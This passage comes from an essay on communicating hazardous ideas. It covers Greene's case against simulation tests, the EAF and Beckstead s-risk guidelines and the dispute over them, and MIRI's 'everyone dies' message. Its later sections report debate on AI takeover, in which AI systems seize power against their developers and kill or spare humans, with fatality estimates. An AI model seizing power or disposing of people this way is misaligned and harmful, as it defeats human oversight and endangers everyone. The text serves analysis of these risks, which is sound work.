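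A test that found no sign of a simulation would be safe but would tell us very little. Chalmers observed in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that the simulators could simulate any evidence that we are not in a simulation. Greene compares running such a test to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. An empty chamber is weak evidence that the gun is unloaded, and a shot would show that it was loaded but kill the player.

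Let $K$ be the value of learning that we live in a simulation, $D$ the harm of losing our world, and $q$ the probability that a successful test would make the simulators shut us down. A successful test has an expected value of $K - qD$, which is negative whenever $q$ is greater than $K/D$. If losing the world is a billion times as bad as the knowledge is good, any chance of a shutdown above one in a billion is too high. The probability that we live in a simulation does not affect this comparison, because we could gain the knowledge or suffer the loss only if we live in one.

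Greene thinks scientists already accept this way of reasoning. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, a safety group investigated whether its particle collisions could destroy the Earth and concluded that they posed no threat. Greene argues that if the group had found even a 0.001 per cent chance of disaster, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to go on.

He makes a related argument against building ancestor simulations at all. In his example, a computer scientist called Margaret has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program ends any in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. If Margaret decides to run the program, the other Margarets probably reasoned the same way, so she is probably simulated and about to die. If she decides not to, the original Margaret probably decided the same,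 so there are probably no simulations and she is safe. Greene concludes that she should not run it. If all civilisations reasoned like this, none would build ancestor simulations, and we would have more reason to think our world is real.

### Replies to Greene

In his essay *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects that the simulators would have to be both brilliant and careless. He argues that anyone able to simulate billions of conscious people could monitor them, and so would know about the experiments years in advance. They could correct any flaw the experiments were looking for, or make the instruments give false readings. Ours would also not be the first simulated civilisation to think of looking. Alexander takes the danger from heavy computing more seriously, but expects that we will have superintelligent AI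 to advise us by the time it arises.

This makes it much less likely that a test would succeed. It doesn't entirely remove the risk if one did, because simulators who let a test succeed may not be as attentive as Alexander describes. One commenter suggested that our simulator might be a graduate student who runs thousands of simulations and checks on them a day or two later. But a student who isn't watching also wouldn't notice our discovery and shut down the simulation, at least not right away.

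Greene may also be wrong about what the simulators want. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, point out that the simulators may live in a simulation themselves. If there are two levels of simulation above the unsimulated reality, and we are equally likely to be on either, there is an even chance that our simulators are simulated too. With more levels, the chance is higher. Simulators who suspected they were in a simulation would be very interested in what happens when a civilisation discovers that it is in one, and might even shut down simulations whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to find out.

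They also doubt that the discovery would change history much. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change, and most already believe that someone created the world. Even if it did change history, people in an unsimulated world could reach the same belief through a faulty experiment, so the simulators might want to know what would follow. This is the most damaging reply to Greene's account of motives, although nobody knows how calmly people would take the news.

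Greene anticipated that critics would compare his argument to Pascal's wager. He replied that Pascal relied on an infinite reward, whereas his own argument needs only a finite loss and a specific hypothesis supported by how people use simulations today. That answers the technical objections to infinite values, but not Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's point that if a small chance of disaster is enough to forbid a test, a small chance that the simulators will end worlds that don't test is enough to require one. To answer this point, Greene has to show that one danger is more probable than the other, and there is very little evidence about the simulators' motives.

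Bostrom nevertheless sides with Greene on what to do, and thinks we should probably not run an experiment that could give clear evidence either way. He doubts that anyone could design one, for much the same reason as Alexander. He compares attempts to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion. He considers this foolish because it cannot work, and thinks it would be even more foolish if it could.

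### A warning printed in a newspaper

In August 2019, Greene took his argument to the public in a *New York Times* opinion article, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation? Let's Not Find Out* (Greene 2019). He warned that the experiments could annihilate our universe. He compared them to patients in a drug trial learning who is getting the placebo, which forces the researchers to cancel the trial.

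Greene's article in the *New York Times* did not do what it warned against, though it seems odd to print such a warning in a newspaper with millions of readers. Alexander joked that the simulators probably read it too. Greene objects to observations that people could make only inside a simulation. People in an unsimulated world could follow the same philosophical argument and print the same article, so neither the argument nor the article would make our history differ from theirs. Bostrom gives this as the reason his own argument is safe to discuss.

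Publishing could still create an attention hazard by interesting someone in a test they would not otherwise have thought of running. That risk was probably small, because the proposals had already been widely covered. As far as Greene knew, none of the physicists proposing such tests had considered the danger, and he could not warn them without describing it. In Roko's case, by contrast, the supposed danger came from understanding the argument, so explaining it in a warning would spread the danger.

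The article was less guarded than the paper, however. In the paper, Greene called his conclusions provisional and described a shutdown as one possibility among many. He discussed simulations run for entertainment, and the chance that the simulators would reward us for finding out. The article said the results would be either extremely uninteresting or "spectacularly dangerous". Futurism, a technology news site, repeated the warning and added that we might be rebooted or "blinked out of existence".

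Some critics would not discuss the subject at all. When Chalmers published *Reality+*, a book that takes the simulation hypothesis seriously, Current Affairs' *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a "Simulation"* (2022) likened the question to a philosophy class on whether one's hands are real, which the writer had given up after a semester. Bostrom is also identified with the idea even when he is discussing other subjects. *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Christian's Futurism article on Bostrom's views about extinction, introduced him as the author of the simulation paper.

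### How writers on AI risk handle it

People who write about AI risk now tend to mention simulation briefly or not at all, even when they think it matters. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI systems seized power. He says in a parenthesis that the possibility that we are in a simulation "poses a huge complication that I won't elaborate on here". He adds in a footnote that if we are in one, his estimates assume the simulators let it continue faithfully. The estimates therefore leave out the chance of a shutdown.

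The notes later list simulation as one of several reasons an AI might spare people. A distant civilisation that cared about humans could simulate AIs that had just taken power and reward the ones that kept their humans alive. An AI that could not rule out being in one of these simulations would then have a reason to keep its humans alive. Greenblatt says it is unclear how this would work out.

With his one-sentence parenthesis, he tells readers that he has left out something he considers large, and they can ask him about it or look it up. By contrast, the forum post *Our Reality* argues at length that a runaway AI is probably simulating our universe to learn what rival AIs it may meet in space. A reader who wanted to know how many people would die in a takeover would have to work through a cosmology first. The parenthesis works less well in a speech to legislators, who are likely to ask what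 the complication is.

### Whether it changes what a policymaker should do

The risk of a shutdown makes little difference to most decisions about AI. Bostrom advises people who live in a simulation to do roughly what they would do anyway. A legislator deciding whether AI developers should have to report accidents has the same reasons to vote for or against the law if the world is simulated. A speaker can leave the risk out of that conversation with little loss to the legislator, who could not act on it because nobody knows what would make a shutdown less likely in general.

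But a few decisions bear on it directly. A science agency might have to decide whether to fund one of the tests that Greene opposes, or another body whether to allow very detailed simulations of human societies. Researchers already use crude ones, and Saad (2023) wrote about their dangers in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* partly to help people decide whether and how to develop more powerful versions. Greene's argument applies to simulations that could contain further simulations, because these could multiply without limit. He thinks ordinary computing carries less risk, even on an enormous scale, because the simulators could predict how much computing power it would need. His argument therefore gives governments a reason to be wary of ancestor simulations, but hardly any reason to restrict data centres.

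Superintelligent AI may be another exception. Bostrom thinks the possibility of living in a simulation could plausibly affect what such a system chooses to do, and could matter both ethically and prudentially to how people should build one. This is more relevant to the engineers who decide what an AI should value than to most legislators, and Bostrom does not claim to know what the engineers should do differently.

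Even where the subject is relevant, it gives weak guidance, because the advice depends on what one guesses the simulators want. An agency reviewing a proposed test should hear Greene's warning so that it understands why anyone considered the test dangerous. It should also hear the replies, because otherwise it might reject a harmless experiment.

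## Written guidelines on discussing futures of extreme suffering

Roko and Greene each decided alone how much to tell the public about a frightening idea. In 2019 the staff of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a small European charity that works to reduce s-risks, tried to agree on an approach with everyone who wrote about the subject, and produced a set of guidelines. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion set for people who worry mainly about human extinction. That July, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million. EAF didn't publish its guidelines until December, after a philosopher who had received them privately attacked them on his website. In 2020 EAF renamed its s-risk work the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

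### Why s-risks are harder to discuss than extinction

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone want to prevent it. Someone who hears that the future might contain suffering on an enormous scale could instead decide that humanity should die out first. This depends partly on how much weight the person gives to suffering. Suppose the future will hold ten times as much happiness as suffering. A person who weighs the two equally will think that future worth having, but one who thinks suffering matters twenty times as much will think it worse than no future and might welcome extinction.

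S-risks can also distress people. In its public plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that threats by powerful AI systems against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. A reader replied, "Thanks, this is pretty horrifying", then asked whether the minds involved would be artificial. EAF's sentence contained no imagery, so a dry style evidently doesn't remove all the horror. But a reader who responds with technical questions probably wasn't harmed much, and one remark is weak evidence about readers in general.

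A detailed account of what altruists most dread could also help someone threaten them, which would make it an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Unlike Roko's basilisk, this risk does not depend on an unusual decision theory, since ordinary hostage-takers already exploit what their victims care about.

Finally, the subject sounds odd. Jonas Vollmer, one of EAF's two directors, confirmed to the same reader that the s-risks EAF had in mind mostly involve artificial sentience. The warning therefore makes sense only to a listener who accepts that software could suffer, and that the amount of such suffering could be astronomical.

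### What EAF asked writers to do

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, were mainly concerned that pessimism could lead to violence. They thought that people who held three beliefs together were particularly likely to do harm:

1. On its present course, the future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. One should always do whatever has the best expected results from one's own point of view, even if it breaks common-sense rules and almost everyone else objects.
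3. One should take one's beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

They already argued against the second belief, but expected some people to hold it anyway. They considered the third a core idea of effective altruism and did not want to discourage it in general. They therefore proposed to advocate the first belief less. They knew of no specific case in which anyone had committed such violence.

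The guidelines asked writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They also asked writers to consider how people might garble their ideas when retelling them, and to reconsider publishing anything centred on destroying the world. Writers could instead send such work privately to other researchers.

Under the guidelines, anyone who still wanted to publish on whether the future would be good should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position. Where appropriate, they should add that many effective altruists accept those arguments. Vollmer and colleagues suggested works to cite, including Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future. They also wanted writers to promote compromise between people with different values.

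Their last request was to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where the main point required them, and to put them in context. They feared that such descriptions would provoke rash decisions and make particular outcomes seem more likely than they are. This is the evocation hazard again, although their concern was what an upset reader might do. They did not cite the reader's own distress as a reason, or the danger of giving ideas to someone who makes threats.

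Vollmer and colleagues also considered EAF's interests. If others came to mistrust the s-risk community, they could exclude it from work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Good relations would bring joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors. Attempts to cause extinction would also probably fail or backfire, and so increase suffering. This last argument should matter even to a reader who cares only about reducing suffering.

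The guidelines told writers not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty if they could not reconcile it with cooperation. A writer could follow them, publish nothing false, and still mislead readers. For example, an article about practical measures might leave readers unaware that its author expects the future to be bad overall. The checklist by Vollmer and colleagues has writers ask whether their least sophisticated reader could come away thinking the future is worse than the writer believes, but it has no question about readers who come away too hopeful.

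The gap matters less if few of these writers were pessimists. According to Vollmer and colleagues, most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive. They thought the best case for working on s-risks rested on strong moral assumptions or on how few others were doing it. A writer who shared their optimism would hide nothing by leaving out a gloomy forecast. The request was much more demanding for the minority who expected a bad future.

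### What Beckstead asked in return

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for organisations that discuss longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major priority. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future containing great suffering, and not to suggest that longtermism is only about preventing extinction or that all will be well if humanity survives. He also asked them to state the assumptions their claims depend on, for example that future lives will be good on average. MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Bostrom and Toby Ord were among those who endorsed the guidelines.

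Beckstead also asked writers to discuss ways of preventing astronomical suffering if they felt comfortable and thought it might help. But he recommended this only for receptive audiences, such as "advanced audiences that are especially open to unusual ideas". His reasoning is much like Duleba's about weirdness points, except that Beckstead varied the message by audience.

His honesty clause was more detailed than EAF's. He said it would be counterproductive for anyone to follow his advice by treating ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be, or by citing work they did not think deserved it. He suggested in a footnote that writers could ease some conflicts by explaining why they were discussing these issues, which would mean telling readers that cooperation with other groups had influenced the choice of topics.

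Under the arrangement, EAF's writers would say less about a bad future, and more widely read authors would say more about s-risks. Stefan Torges, EAF's other director, described this as a win for everyone when he sent both documents to the philosopher Simon Knutsson in July 2019. He acknowledged that EAF would promote pessimism and s-risks less, but said it had already commented on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book, *The Precipice*. If the aim was for more people to learn that surviving is not enough, a few pages in a popular book could do more than many articles on a specialist website.

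### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson was a doctoral student at Stockholm University and a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, EAF's research arm. In *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Knutsson (2019) accused the people responsible for the guidelines of influencing public debate about ethics behind the scenes.

Both documents told recipients to ask permission before sharing them, and Beckstead's also said that it "was not intended for publication". EAF sent its guidelines to the most active authors and wanted the guidelines to apply to everything from social media posts to scholarly publications. Knutsson understood them to be binding on people EAF employed or funded. He also wrote that someone had told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

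Knutsson gave examples of how EAF's managers used their influence. A journal had accepted his paper "The World Destruction Argument", which answers the standard objection that anyone who thinks only suffering counts would have to favour destroying the world. Knutsson points out that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, face a similar difficulty, because they would have to favour killing everyone if happier beings could take our place. Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract, and dropped the matter when he refused. Vollmer said he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum if the post had framed the subject as "world destruction".

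These were requests, and no one stopped Knutsson from publishing. He accepted that people may suggest changes to a paper at any stage. He objected to this suggestion because it came from an organisation that had just received a large grant, and because Beckstead, whose moral views the paper challenged, was one of the two people who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive. He asked why supporters of classical utilitarianism worried only about pessimists, since their own view can also seem to justify killing. This is partly unfair to Beckstead, who warned his readers that naive versions of utilitarian thinking could cause direct harm and asked them to promote ideas that discourage extremism. But Beckstead did not ask anyone to stop saying that the future could be astronomically good, whereas EAF asked its writers to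 say less about how it could be bad.

### Whether the grant depended on the guidelines

Knutsson's most serious suggestion was that Open Philanthropy might have paid EAF partly to silence pessimistic views. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He published no document showing such a condition.

Knutsson put the question to both EAF and Open Philanthropy. In *Message exchange with EAF* (2019), he reports that Torges first said he could not share further information and then said EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. According to his summary in *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (2019), Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public page about the grant.

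On that page, *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt ambivalent about EAF. It believed that such speculative work on suffering could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It said a major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches that emphasise goals shared by people with different values. The page does not mention the guidelines, but EAF linked them to the grant in its review of 2019. EAF expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

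So Open Philanthropy did want to change how EAF communicated, and EAF thought the guidelines helped it attract money. This doesn't show that the grant was conditional on the guidelines. But when a funder and a grantee both decline to answer a direct question about a condition, outsiders have some reason to be suspicious.

### The replies

EAF gave its fullest public answer in the same review. It said it agreed with some community members' suggestion to make the guidelines transparent to the community. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, EAF had been waiting to hear whether Beckstead's endorsers wanted to publish his guidelines too. EAF listed among its mistakes that it had not sought feedback systematically or published the full guidelines sooner, but it did not concede that the advice itself was wrong.

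A reader of the review objected instead that the exchange was lopsided, because writers focused on suffering had to present arguments against their own moral views, while those focused on extinction only had to mention s-risks, which they already considered bad. Vollmer answered that both documents asked people to mention moral uncertainty and arguments important to the other side while representing their own views honestly. He added that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that most of the people EAF had consulted favoured the guidelines. The reader still thought the two sides treated each other's concerns differently, but allowed that the arrangement might be fair anyway.

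The same reader asked whether the guidelines would discourage someone from arguing that other causes deserve more attention than preventing extinction. Vollmer's short answer was "sure, that seems fine". He was more hesitant about advocating voluntary extinction, which he said might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing. His first answer is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, because one of the main reasons to care less about preventing extinction is that the future might be bad overall, and EAF recommended leaving that out.

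Most people who discussed Knutsson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum disliked it. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Wildeford, who had popularised weirdness points five years earlier, called guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "very reasonable". He also criticised Knutsson for making little attempt to check his claims or to let the people he accused reply. Another commenter thought a better-researched essay a third as long could have been valuable. The complaint about checking is fair, and Knutsson admitted he had not done all the research he might have. But it applies less to his claims about the guidelines than to his other accusations, because he quoted the documents themselves.

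The secrecy is harder to defend than the advice. Many editors ask writers to avoid gratuitous horror and to give the other side's case. But someone who read several articles on s-risks in mid-2019 could not have known that some of the writers might have followed shared guidance about what to leave out, and so could not allow for it. Publishing the guidelines would have done EAF little harm, since they contained no dangerous information, and keeping them private made them look worse when they came out.

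### What the researchers now show the public

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* names s-risks as its subject, then puts practical work on conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems first and the danger from malevolent people or AI systems second. It does not describe what the suffering would be like or discuss whether the future will be good overall. In these respects it follows EAF's advice. It also links to the previous year's review, which describes the guidelines, so readers can find out that there was a policy. CLR had intended to assess the guidelines' effects by the end of 2020, but postponed this by a few months. It was still uncertain how to spread its research, and most of its talks that year were to effective altruism and AI safety organisations.

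The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is open about the stranger parts of its work. Its public list of grants includes £1,200 paid in March 2026 for "Research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents". This is one of the field's oddest subjects, and the grant's title does not explain what it has to do with suffering. Where CLR leaves out a recipient's name, it says that the recipient asked it to.

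Putting conflict between AI systems first would also suit a legislator. Research on how such systems could bargain without carrying out threats would be useful even if nobody suffered on an astronomical scale, so an adviser could recommend it without mentioning s-risks. That approach would not work for every decision. EAF also considered it very important to study whether to campaign for the rights of digital minds, and an adviser could hardly explain that question without saying that such minds might suffer.

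## Saying "everyone dies" when some human minds might be kept

EAF privately asked writers to say less about how bad the future might be. In May 2024 MIRI publicly promised to do the opposite and give policymakers the "full unvarnished message". Duleba wrote in MIRI's communications strategy that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. They wanted her to stay within the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice publicly without being dismissed, and to build up credibility rather than use it up by being weird. She rejected the advice and wrote that MIRI wanted to shatter the window.

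Duleba thought plenty of organisations were already taking the usual political approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their message in public. She also thought audiences recognise political speech and discount it. Above all, she believed only the whole truth would persuade governments to impose the halt MIRI wanted. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI for a while.

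The message was that everyone would die, including the policymakers' own children, and much of the dispute in the comments was about the word "everyone".

### Greenblatt's objection

In a comment on MIRI's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that an AI takeover would probably not kill literally everyone. By a takeover he means that AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He estimated that, if this happened, there would be a 20 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad. He still takes the danger seriously and works full-time to reduce it.

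He thought the arguments for total extinction were weak and that MIRI had not answered the best objections to them. He suspected that MIRI had made the claim central to its message because it is easy to say. He wrote that reasonable people who hear that AI will kill literally everyone will ask whether that is true, and that MIRI should be able to defend its answer. He argued that the more often MIRI made such claims without defending them, the more its potential allies would have to distance themselves from it.

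Greenblatt was warning that the simple message "everyone dies" could damage MIRI's credibility with the people who knew the subject best, whereas the idea of weirdness points suggests that a simple message protects a speaker's credibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who said in the same discussion that his views were similar to MIRI's but less extreme, also put the probability of literal extinction below 50 per cent. He called this cold comfort, because some of the alternatives were about as bad.

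Greenblatt suggested that MIRI either say misaligned AI would kill "high fractions of humanity, including their children", or make a serious case that an AI would keep nothing more than some brain scans. He was happy for MIRI to say "everyone" for a scenario in which an AI physically killed all humans and sold scans of a few to aliens, although he thought the scans deserved a mention in some places. His main complaint was that MIRI had left out people who might go on living.

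Duleba's reply about weirdness points therefore dealt mostly with a case that Greenblatt had conceded. She wrote only briefly about living people, saying that whatever an AI was trying to do, there was almost certainly a better way to do it than by running human body farms like those in the film *The Matrix*. One critic called this a straw man, saying the claim was that an AI might care about people slightly, much as humans care about wildlife, and spend a tiny share of its resources on them, not that it would find human bodies useful. Greenblatt added that if an AI kept people for their own sake, they would probably get whatever they wanted that took few resources to provide, and most people want to stay physically alive.

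The same critic noticed that Duleba had refused to hoard credibility in the strategy, but was now declining to discuss a scenario because doing so would damage credibility. The critic also quoted Yudkowsky, who had said that one scenario, in which a powerful agency cares about humans, avoided "any weirdness that I don't expect Earthlings to think about validly". The critic thought that someone who keeps information from listeners because they might reason badly about it is not being straightforward.

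No other slogan pleased everyone. Greenblatt proposed "AIs might violently takeover the world", but Duleba thought it sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans band together and beat the robots. She wanted to convey a total loss of control. Another participant considered saying that AI would totally disempower humanity, but expected people to answer that capitalism had already done that.

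### Bensinger's threshold

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Duleba on communications, did not think people at MIRI would be comfortable saying that AI was going to kill everyone if they thought it was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. He later wrote that he would not use such confident language himself if he thought humanity had even a 10 per cent chance of getting a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he considered these outcomes far less likely. Even if an AI did store brain scans for trade, he thought there was less than a 1 per cent chance that it would meet aliens who wanted them and that a flourishing human civilisation would result.

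Bensinger said that some of his colleagues were less pessimistic and that he did not expect them to use the slogan. He also said he had flagged the subject as one where MIRI might slip into deceiving people. If MIRI's staff came to expect that humanity would lose the future but some people would survive, he wanted the message to change, even if it became less punchy.

Tying the slogan to a number is useful because critics can then ask what number the speaker holds. It is less clear what number MIRI's leaders held. Nate Soares, who leads the institute with Yudkowsky, discussed the matter a year earlier in comments on his post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He thought it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future, whether on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien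 zoo, or even around a star. He also confirmed that he had not thought about the question much.

Soares thought it unlikely that humanity would survive in the ordinary sense while confined to the solar system with primitive technology. The other futures he found plausible all involved something he would count as death, such as an AI burning people's bodies before anyone restored their minds. His position is consistent with Bensinger's threshold only if listeners use "die" the way he does.

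He saw no need to add a caveat about exotic afterlives. Most people say they believe in an afterlife, he argued, but they don't mention heaven when they warn their friends that something will kill them.

A critic answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares cared most about the galaxies, but talk of death was more likely to win people over, so the critic thought Soares should examine the claim that everyone dies as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient. The critic compared the claim to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everybody. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

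### Whether listeners would see a difference

Kaj Sotala, another participant in the MIRI discussion, thought most reasonable people would not care about Greenblatt's distinction. He thought that if they heard an AI might keep some humans as brain scans and perhaps treat them cruelly, they would regard this as equivalent to everyone being killed or worse, and would see the correction as nitpicking.

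Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that Greenblatt was suggesting humans might get a solar system or two and lead decent lives there, not that they would be kept as mistreated scans, and he thought this mattered a good deal. Greenblatt confirmed this, but stressed that a horrible violent conflict was also reasonably likely. Someone else called even the solar system an utter loss, because humanity would lose almost everything it could have built elsewhere. Habryka replied that he felt very differently about all the stars exploding than about the Earth exploding, and wasn't sure enough about morality to dismiss the feeling.

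A participant called Linch explained why people kept misunderstanding each other. When people at MIRI said that an AI might be a bit nice, they seemed to imagine it saving human brain-states on a hard drive to trade with more competent aliens. Others who used the same words imagined a violent coup that killed some share of humanity and left the rest living fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. Linch expected the average person to find the hard drive scenario much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

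Sotala is probably right about the hard drive. In a comment on Greenblatt's later *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader suggested that many people would fear being uploaded (having a computer run a copy of their mind) more than they fear death. Religious people who hope their souls will live on might prefer an ordinary death to an alien zoo. This supports Duleba's guess that brain scans would reassure nobody, but it isn't a reason to leave out the coup, because a parent would surely want to know whether their children had a fair chance of surviving it.

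All of this was guesswork about how other people would react. One participant in the MIRI discussion wrote that the average policymaker they had met would not feel deceived if exotic scenarios were left out, unless the conversation had gone on for hours or the policymaker had asked about them. Another thought that few policymakers saw much difference between 99 per cent of people dying and 100 per cent. Neither addressed the case where half of humanity survives, which is closer to what Greenblatt had in mind. A commenter on his notes proposed an online poll on whether people would count an upload without clear consent as death, which would be an easy way to replace some of the guesses with evidence.

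### Why an AI might spare people

Both sides agree that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that such an AI would not need to hate people to kill them. Living things contain energy that it could use. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would be safer than watching them forever. When cars made most horses unnecessary, their numbers collapsed, and the horses that remain are there because some people like having them around.

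The disagreement is about whether the AI would have a reason to keep people. One possible reason is that it might care about them slightly. Developers train AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in reply to Soares that a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He thought preferences form messily, and he knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that ruled out such slight concern.

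An AI that did not care about people at all might still keep them to trade. As it spread through space, it could meet aliens who would trade for living humans or records of them. It could also trade acausally with others it could never meet. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation might spare people in case the simulators rewarded it.

The prospect of trade gives an AI less reason to keep humans alive than to store them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that some buyers might want a flourishing human civilisation, others a pristine copy of humanity as it was in our time, and others an interesting exhibit. A stored copy could be sold to nearly all of them, so an AI that hoped to trade might scan people instead of leaving them alone. The commenter thought 10 per cent was too high an estimate of the chance that trade would let us straightforwardly survive.

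Greenblatt found it hard to believe that the highest bidder would want something about as bad for humans as killing them. He expected most buyers to be motivated by what people themselves wanted. But he acknowledged that an AI might harm humans to threaten someone who cared about them, which could leave those humans worse off than dead. Soares was sceptical of the whole approach. He wrote that one form of acausal cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

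### Whether a tiny cost is small enough

Greenblatt's case relies on the claim that an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. He imagines an AI that builds factories at full speed until it can make shelters, moves everyone into them, and then carries on. The AI would lose resources mainly through the delay, because the universe is expanding and an AI that sets off later can reach fewer galaxies. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Leaving the Earth intact would take more, but probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

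Christiano had made a similar estimate in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend much more than that on things such as protecting the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI with even a faint wish for people to survive might therefore give up the resources needed to keep them alive.

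Yudkowsky argued against a cruder version of the argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say that a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the area around the Sun, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

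We also could not count on selling the AI something in return. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky pointed out that this result assumes the weaker party continues to exist. It does not show that a superintelligence would gain more from what we could make with our sunlight than from using that sunlight itself. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but people sent many of them to glue factories because their work was worth less than their hay.

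This answers the enthusiasts but doesn't refute Christiano's argument. Yudkowsky wrote that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He also calculated that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted us alive could easily spare that much power. He believes developers have no way to make an AI want this, but he didn't argue for that there.

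Soares had two replies to the suggestion that an AI might slightly want to keep us. He thought it was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem to make an AI that would care about us even a tiny bit once it was very capable and had reflected on its aims. He also thought an AI that cared about something rather like humans might replace us with an improved version. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature but end up removing the suffering of wild animals and adjusting the rest to their taste.

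A commenter on Greenblatt's notes found another gap in the argument. Caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they want variety. If saving the Earth takes the resources of one galaxy, the AI will do it only if it prefers the Earth to whatever else it would have done with a hundred billion stars. Even if that galaxy is only a billionth of the total, the AI could have a better use for it.

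Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, based on respect for what people want. He said this respect would probably stop even people who try to do the most good overall from killing everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, and he thought an AI could plausibly have a little of it. Other commenters said he was generalising from a single example, humans. This is the most important disagreement in the debate. If an AI has scruples about killing people, they are likely to survive when sparing them takes few resources, but if it only weighs their survival against other uses of those resources, the small amount needed hardly matters. Nobody has observed an AI with the power to make such a choice, so both sides are reasoning from analogies.

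### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) all assume that a takeover has already happened. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader asked him to repeat this assumption in the conclusion, because people who skimmed the post might think he was giving the overall chance of extinction. If the chance of a takeover were 40 per cent, for example, a 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover would mean a 10 per cent chance overall.

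His broad definition of death includes an AI rewiring people's brains so that they approve of it, and uploading people who would object even after thinking it over. It excludes uploads that people accept. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover leaves every human dead in this sense within 300 years.

He begins with the danger that rapid industrial growth would make the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. But there is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, or be racing other AIs, or never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves

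$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

or about a 70 per cent chance that people are safe from this danger. He raises it to about 75 per cent, partly because the AI might have a strong motive to save people and partly because it might not want to grow quickly. The remaining 25 per cent is his chance that a high fraction of people die this way, and it includes a 15 per cent chance that nobody survives.

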